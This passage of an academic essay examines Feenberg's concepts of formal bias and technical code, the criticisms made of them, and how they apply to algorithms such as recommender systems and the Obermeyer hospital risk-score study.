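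Kirkpatrick also objects to the distinction Feenberg makes in the 2010 book between "constitutive" bias, which comes from a design, and "implementation" bias, which comes from the setting. Kirkpatrick thinks constitutive bias is hard to tell apart from substantive bias. Marx, for example, described machines that capitalists introduced as weapons against workers' revolts, and the capitalists' motive looks more like fear than cool calculation.

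Part of this criticism applies only to Feenberg's stricter statements. Narrow pavements, another example from the 2010 book, exclude people in wheelchairs without increasing any manager's freedom, but they still favour people who can walk, which is all that the looser definition requires. Feenberg also wrote in 2002 that formal bias implies no necessary feeling of prejudice, which allows for cases where prejudice is present. The mosquito plays the same sound to everyone who passes and harms only the young, because only they can hear it. It therefore works as formal bias does, although its makers had a prejudiced aim. The simplest way to accommodate such cases is to accept that one design can have both kinds of bias, and to examine how it disadvantages people separately from why its makers chose it.

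Feenberg has not answered Kirkpatrick point by point. *Critical Constructivism* lists the book among works on his theory, but he says there that he has avoided addressing criticisms directly. The essay does suggest why he gives motives so little weight. He says Marx did not need to assume that capitalists were greedy or ideologically biased, because competition forced them to act as they did or go out of business. This is a good reason to think that a design can be harmful without a prejudiced designer, though it does not show how many harmful designs had one.

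The disagreement affects whether critics call for a technology to be prohibited or redesigned. Kirkpatrick wants them to be able to say that some devices should not exist at all. He adapts a principle from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it in discussion. Feenberg generally prefers redesign, though he accepts that prohibition is sometimes necessary. Kirkpatrick's principle seems to rule out the mosquito, but it would have to be applied carefully to other devices. Burglars might not agree to locks, for example, so the result depends heavily on what people could reasonably reject.

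### The missing account of equality

The word "reasonably" leads to a more basic objection. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, the American political philosopher Gerald Doppelt argues that Feenberg shows technology could be different but gives no standard for deciding whose interests it should serve. Doppelt is criticising Feenberg's account of democratic change, but the objection applies equally to formal bias, because judging that a system unfairly favours one group requires some idea of what each group is owed.

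Doppelt imagines workers who win safer or more pleasant equipment, with the result that other people lose their jobs or thousands of consumers lose a service they depend on. The workers have gained power over technology, but whether the change is fair depends on what the others have lost and on their position in society. Doppelt also compares two of Feenberg's examples of users changing a technology, the Minitel and the campaign by disabled people for ramps on pavements and public buildings. The Minitel's users got a more enjoyable product and its operator got a more profitable one, which Doppelt regards as the ordinary working of a market. Disabled people gained access to public life that other citizens already had. Doppelt concludes that the ramps are the much stronger case of democratic change because they advance equality.

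He suspects that Feenberg relies on such a standard without stating it. When German and Scandinavian unions won a share in managing firms, Feenberg was disappointed that this led to "no major changes in technical codes". If having a say were enough, Feenberg would have had less reason to be disappointed.

In *Democratizing Technology*, his reply to Doppelt, Feenberg says he judges technology by a different tradition, which values the full development of human capacities. On this view, workers suffer a loss when their machines leave them no use for skill or initiative, whether or not they belong to a disadvantaged minority. He thinks Doppelt's focus on oppressed groups misses a loss of control that affects nearly everyone. He also rejects Doppelt's view that the AIDS patients' campaign was democratic chiefly because it raised the standing of gay men. Feenberg thinks it mattered because terminally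 ill people asserted their rights as patients.

Feenberg argues that the criteria for deciding which capacities deserve development come from history. The democratic revolutions, the abolition of slavery and universal schooling have each widened our idea of what people can become, and we can judge later struggles by whether they continue in that direction. He calls it "a legitimate complaint" that philosophers of technology rarely work out such arguments in detail.

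Doppelt raises a further difficulty about ownership. An employer accused of using a biased test might argue only that the firm is private and its owners may hire as they please, without claiming that the test is efficient. Showing that other designs would work does not answer a claim about the owners' rights. Feenberg replies that when public health or legal rights are at stake, businesses seldom rely on property rights alone and usually add that their freedom serves the public interest in efficiency. This reply is plausible for pollution and dangerous products, but less helpful where the law allows the practice and the people it harms are still trying to establish that they have a right.

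Feenberg's standard settles some cases. Under it, the schools that left B with 20 qualified applicants are at fault, because they failed to develop abilities that the children had. It also gives the college a reason not to reserve its course for people who already have the skills. It is less helpful when people have competing claims to the same thing. If an employer has 50 jobs and 70 qualified applicants, 50 from A and 20 from B, all 70 could develop their capacities in the work, and the standard does not determine which 20 to turn away.

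## How the concepts have been applied to algorithms

Feenberg applied the technical code to computers long before he discussed algorithms by name. In his 2002 book he calls the computer an ambivalent technology, because managers can use it either to replace skilled workers or to give them more information and more say. He draws on two studies from the 1980s. Larry Hirschhorn argued that automated machinery breaks down in ways its designers did not foresee, so a factory still needs operators who can learn and improvise. Shoshana Zuboff found that managers were reluctant to share the knowledge computers produced, because their position depended on knowing more than the workers did.

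### Computers, artificial intelligence and platforms

In the same book, Feenberg attributes a technical code to the computer profession, consisting of the rules and procedures programmers follow when they make standard design decisions. He thinks this code defines the computer as an instrument of control. His counterexample is the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose engineers wrote a conferencing program for project groups in 1986. The company left the content to its employees, who eventually ran about 15,000 conferences, including sports clubs, a group for people with multiple sclerosis and a discussion of Heidegger.

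Feenberg also discusses neural networks, which learn patterns from examples instead of following written rules. He thought they were still in their infancy and compared their learning to an apprenticeship. Elsewhere in the chapter, he associates programmed machines with control from above, and self-organising systems such as the brain with democracy, in which people both govern and are governed. Neural networks have since become the main form of AI, and companies use them for control as readily as they used older programs. Who chooses a machine's examples and target seems to matter more politically than how it learns.

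In his 2022 interview, Feenberg traces automation from the Jacquard loom, through Charles Babbage's attempt to calculate navigational tables by machine, to the computers built after the Second World War. Computers allowed managers to automate office work as well as factory work. Deskilling then spread to schools and government departments, which have no private owners. Feenberg concludes that capitalism depends less on private ownership than on organising cooperative work from above. This conclusion extends his theory to public bodies that use algorithms.

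In the same interview, Feenberg compares the technical code to an algorithm. The comparison is apt in that one principle can shape many designs, much as one program processes many cases. But a computer carries out its instructions exactly, while engineers interpret a technical code, argue about it and sometimes ignore it.

Feenberg says less about online platforms. *Critical Constructivism*, reprinted in Cressman's 2022 collection on Feenberg's work, *The Necessity of Critique*, observes that the Internet once enhanced public debate but has come under the control of a few large corporations. Feenberg's 2017 book contrasts an Internet built for communities with one built for business, and holds that the Internet's technical code depends on which actors prevail. Romele, in *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?* (2022), objects that community and business are hard to separate, because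 platforms turn social relations into data and make money from them. A design that lets people talk freely may therefore suit the business well.

### Recommender systems and behaviourism

The most direct application of both concepts to algorithms is *The Behavioral Code*, a chapter by De Jong and Prey (2022) in Cressman's collection. It examines recommender systems, the programs that suggest songs, films and products on services such as Spotify and Netflix. De Jong and Prey argue that these programs use different techniques but are all built on the assumption that people's past behaviour is enough to predict their preferences. They identify this assumption with behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what people do without appealing to inner mental states. In their view, behaviourism is the technical code of recommender systems and gives them a formal bias.

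Their evidence comes mainly from the history of ideas. Although behaviourists wanted a rigorous science and developers want revenue, both aim to predict and control behaviour. Watson left academia for a successful career at an advertising agency. As Cressman summarises the argument, only what people do counts, not why they do it. For example, someone who watches videos until two in the morning and wishes they could stop leaves the same viewing record as someone who enjoys every minute.

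Recommender systems can resemble behaviourism without descending from it. Engineers may rely on clicks because servers can easily record them. GroupLens, an early system described in a 1994 paper that de Jong and Prey cite, used readers' ratings of articles, so engineers have long had an alternative to tracking behaviour. They have also openly debated the behaviourist assumption, for example in a 2016 conference paper entitled "Behaviorism is not enough", which de Jong and Prey also cite. If behaviourism is the technical code, at least some of the people who work under it know about it and disagree with it.

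De Jong and Prey mention several other designs, including Gobo, a news aggregator from the MIT Media Lab whose users move sliders to set the political range, seriousness or rudeness of what they see. These examples support the claim of underdetermination, although they don't show that a company could earn as much from such designs.

The claim of formal bias is harder to support. De Jong and Prey say that the code impoverishes our view of what it is to be human. But that harm falls on everyone, whereas formal bias favours one group over another. The clearest beneficiary is the platform. To show that the code favours some users over others, a critic would need to identify people whom predictions from past behaviour serve worse, and measure the difference.

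### The hospital algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) measured such a difference in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. They studied software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that offered people with complex illnesses extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The researchers cited an industry estimate that tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

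The software used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme. For the other patients in the top 45 per cent, the hospital asked their doctors about enrolment.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers suggested that poorer access to care, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors could help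 explain the lower spending.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

In Feenberg's terms, the social demand was to help the patients who most needed it, and the technical code was the rule of using predicted cost to measure need. This translation missed untreated illness, which generates few bills. It was also one of several workable translations. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent under a model that predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent under one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

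It is harder to say who set the code. The developer chose the target, but its customers wanted to reduce spending, and the American billing system supplied detailed cost records. Public agencies and academic groups had built similar tools, so the choice was common in the field. The case fits Feenberg's wide definition of a code better than his narrow one. Patients had no say in the target, but nothing suggests that anyone chose it to protect managers' freedom.

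The bias was formal. The software applied one formula to everyone and did not use race. *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (Sahlgren, 2024) lists a fairness criterion that requires a prediction to stay the same if someone changes the entry for a trait such as race. The software would automatically pass a simple version of that check because it had no such entry. The unfairness came from using cost as the standard in a country where equally sick people receive unequal care. The case also plausibly meets Feenberg's stricter test of maintaining domination, since patients who had received too little care became less likely to get extra care. If some doctors had treated Black patients worse out of prejudice, substantive bias had also shaped the records used to train the software.

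The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent. Everyone still faced the same standard, with no need for separate cut-offs by race.

In October 2019 New York State regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to stop using it unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule banning discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. The rule also required hospitals to look for risky tools, defined as those that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. A hospital could search diligently and still miss software like Optum's, although the general ban would apply to it. The search is better suited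 to finding substantive bias than formal bias.

### Similar ideas from other starting points

Several writers on computing have reached conclusions close to Feenberg's by other routes, so it is safer to speak of resemblance than of influence. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) grew out of an analysis of actual systems. It calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and it sorts biases by where they come from:

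- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment or from the attempt to make human judgments computable. A flight-booking program, for instance, may always put one airline on the first screen because the screen holds only a few flights.
- Emergent bias appears in use, as when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions where many residents cannot read.

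The hospital software had pre-existing bias, because its data recorded unequal care, and technical bias, because its developer represented need as a number. Formal bias can involve both. For a developer, Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme is more useful than Feenberg's because it shows which stage of the work to examine. Feenberg's theory, however, explains how a questionable choice becomes normal. Once insurers hold years of claims data and whole departments know how to predict costs, few people remember that predicting cost was a choice.

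Green and Viljoen's *Algorithmic Realism* (2020) draws on American legal history. Legal formalists held that judges could reach decisions from rules alone, and legal realists replied that politics and circumstances also shape those decisions. Green and Viljoen use "algorithmic formalism" for a similar attitude among computer scientists, who trust that their methods are neutral, consider only what the model represents, and expect one approach to work in every setting. A developer who checked the hospital software only for the accuracy of its cost predictions would show this attitude. Feenberg has a similar complaint, that people judge systems in isolation from their context. Green and Viljoen go further by identifying habits that a computer science course could change.

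Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) says more about remedies. It responds to the dispute over COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to Weinberg's *Rethinking Fairness* (2022), a survey of 58 critical works, ProPublica reporters found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The program's owner replied that it was equally accurate for both groups. Because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups, an imperfect program could not meet both standards.

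Green proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", in which reformers consider more than the prediction itself. They can reduce the inequality that makes the groups' rates differ, or change the decision so that a bad score does less harm. In the hospital case, that could mean improving access to ordinary care, or enlarging the programme so that fewer sick people depend on their rank. Feenberg gives less guidance than Green on which change to make.

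Green and Feenberg use "formal" and "substantive" in nearly opposite ways. Green's "substantive" fairness is an ideal that takes account of people's actual circumstances, while Feenberg's "substantive" bias means prejudice or unequal standards. Applying one procedure to everyone can make a system formally fair in Green's sense and formally biased in Feenberg's.

Feenberg's theory is particularly useful for asking where standards of fairness come from. Weinberg summarises Ochigame's research on American insurance. When civil rights and feminist campaigners challenged the use of risk classes to set prices, insurers promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter. The argument then moved from whether companies should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate. In effect, the insurers had made a measure of fairness part of the technical code.

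### Behaviour that nobody specified

The model learned from spending records to rank Black patients lower, though nobody at the software company wrote a rule to do so. Developers of larger models often discover what a model does only after training it. Feenberg's technical code works through specifications, so it may seem irrelevant to behaviour that nobody specified.

This objection has a good answer in the case of the hospital software, because the developer did specify the target, which was cost. The disparity followed from that target, since any accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the difference in spending. With learned models, people express the technical code mainly in training, when they choose the target, the records, and the tests a model must pass before release.

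This reply does not cover differences that arise by chance. Two models trained on the same data and target can be equally accurate overall but rank particular patients differently because of random starting values. No social demand explains why a patient qualified under the first model but would not have qualified under the second. Feenberg's theory explains how people choose between designs, but in this case nobody knew there was a choice.

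The theory applies again once someone discovers the behaviour, because the company must then decide whether to keep it. If the developer had kept using cost alone after the 2019 findings, it would have been choosing the disparity knowingly. Companies also affect how soon they find out, since they decide what to test. *Towards a Critical Theory of the Technosystem* (Wolff, 2019) reviews Feenberg's 2017 book together with works by James Bridle and Taina Bucher. Wolff reports Bucher's warning that calling an algorithm a "black box" can help people excuse harm by saying that nobody could have known about it.

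### Systems that users cannot inspect

Feenberg's theory relies heavily on users noticing harm and objecting to it. The AIDS patients knew the rules of the drug trials, and the residents of Flint could smell their water. But patients the hospital software ranked too low didn't notice, because the only effect was that no one offered them extra help.

Van Den Eede (2022), in *The Algorithmic Thing, The Real, and Contestation*, sees this as a general weakness in Feenberg's theory. The theory applies only once someone has recognised a problem, and even experts increasingly struggle to examine systems such as AI. Van Den Eede uses object-oriented ontology, which holds that things always exceed what any encounter with them reveals, to ask how hidden problems come to light. The diagnosis fits the hospital case well, but the researchers there found the disparity by more ordinary means, because they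 had scores, bills and health records for the same patients. Experts discovered the harm before the public complained, which reverses the order that Feenberg usually describes.

People can sometimes object to an algorithm without inspecting it. Wolff describes Bucher's interviews at Scandinavian newspapers, where journalists judged algorithms by the standards of their profession. They thought that readers should see important news and opposing opinions, and that too much automation threatened this. Journalists can compare an algorithm's selections with what an editor would have chosen, but a patient with a single score has nothing to compare it with. Patients would need help from an organisation or regulator with access to many records.

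Wolff also doubts that successful protest will necessarily remove formal bias. Protesters have to put their complaints in terms that experts accept, which may lead them to focus on separate cases of discrimination rather than the design of the whole system. The political theorist Albena Azmanova describes a related problem, the "emancipation paradox", in which people who win something within a system can make the system look more legitimate. A hospital that corrected its target could advertise its ranking as fair without adding any places to the programme. That risk is a poor reason to refuse the correction, which would direct the existing places to sicker people.

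Romele thinks Feenberg trusts too much in reasonable agreement between experts and the public. Companies can often absorb a protest and profit from it. Minitel's operator earned money from the chat services its users had improvised. In 2014 Facebook answered its critics by offering about fifty gender options, which also gave it more detailed data about its users. Romele prefers the "agonistic" politics of the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, in which opponents accept each other's right to take part but don't expect to agree. An agonistic approach to AI would keep open the question of whether to build a system at all, instead of looking for principles that everyone can endorse.

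Feenberg values harmony less than this suggests. In the interview, he describes contemporary society as one of "constant dissensus" and warns that rule by algorithms could co-opt attempts at change. In practice, though, a hospital has to use some target while the argument continues. Romele accepts that a large company may exhaust a small group's resources, and suggests giving opponents equal resources and running innovation in repeated cycles. A hospital could, for example, adopt a target for one year, publish the results for each group, and pay for experts to help patients' representatives challenge the target before it is renewed.
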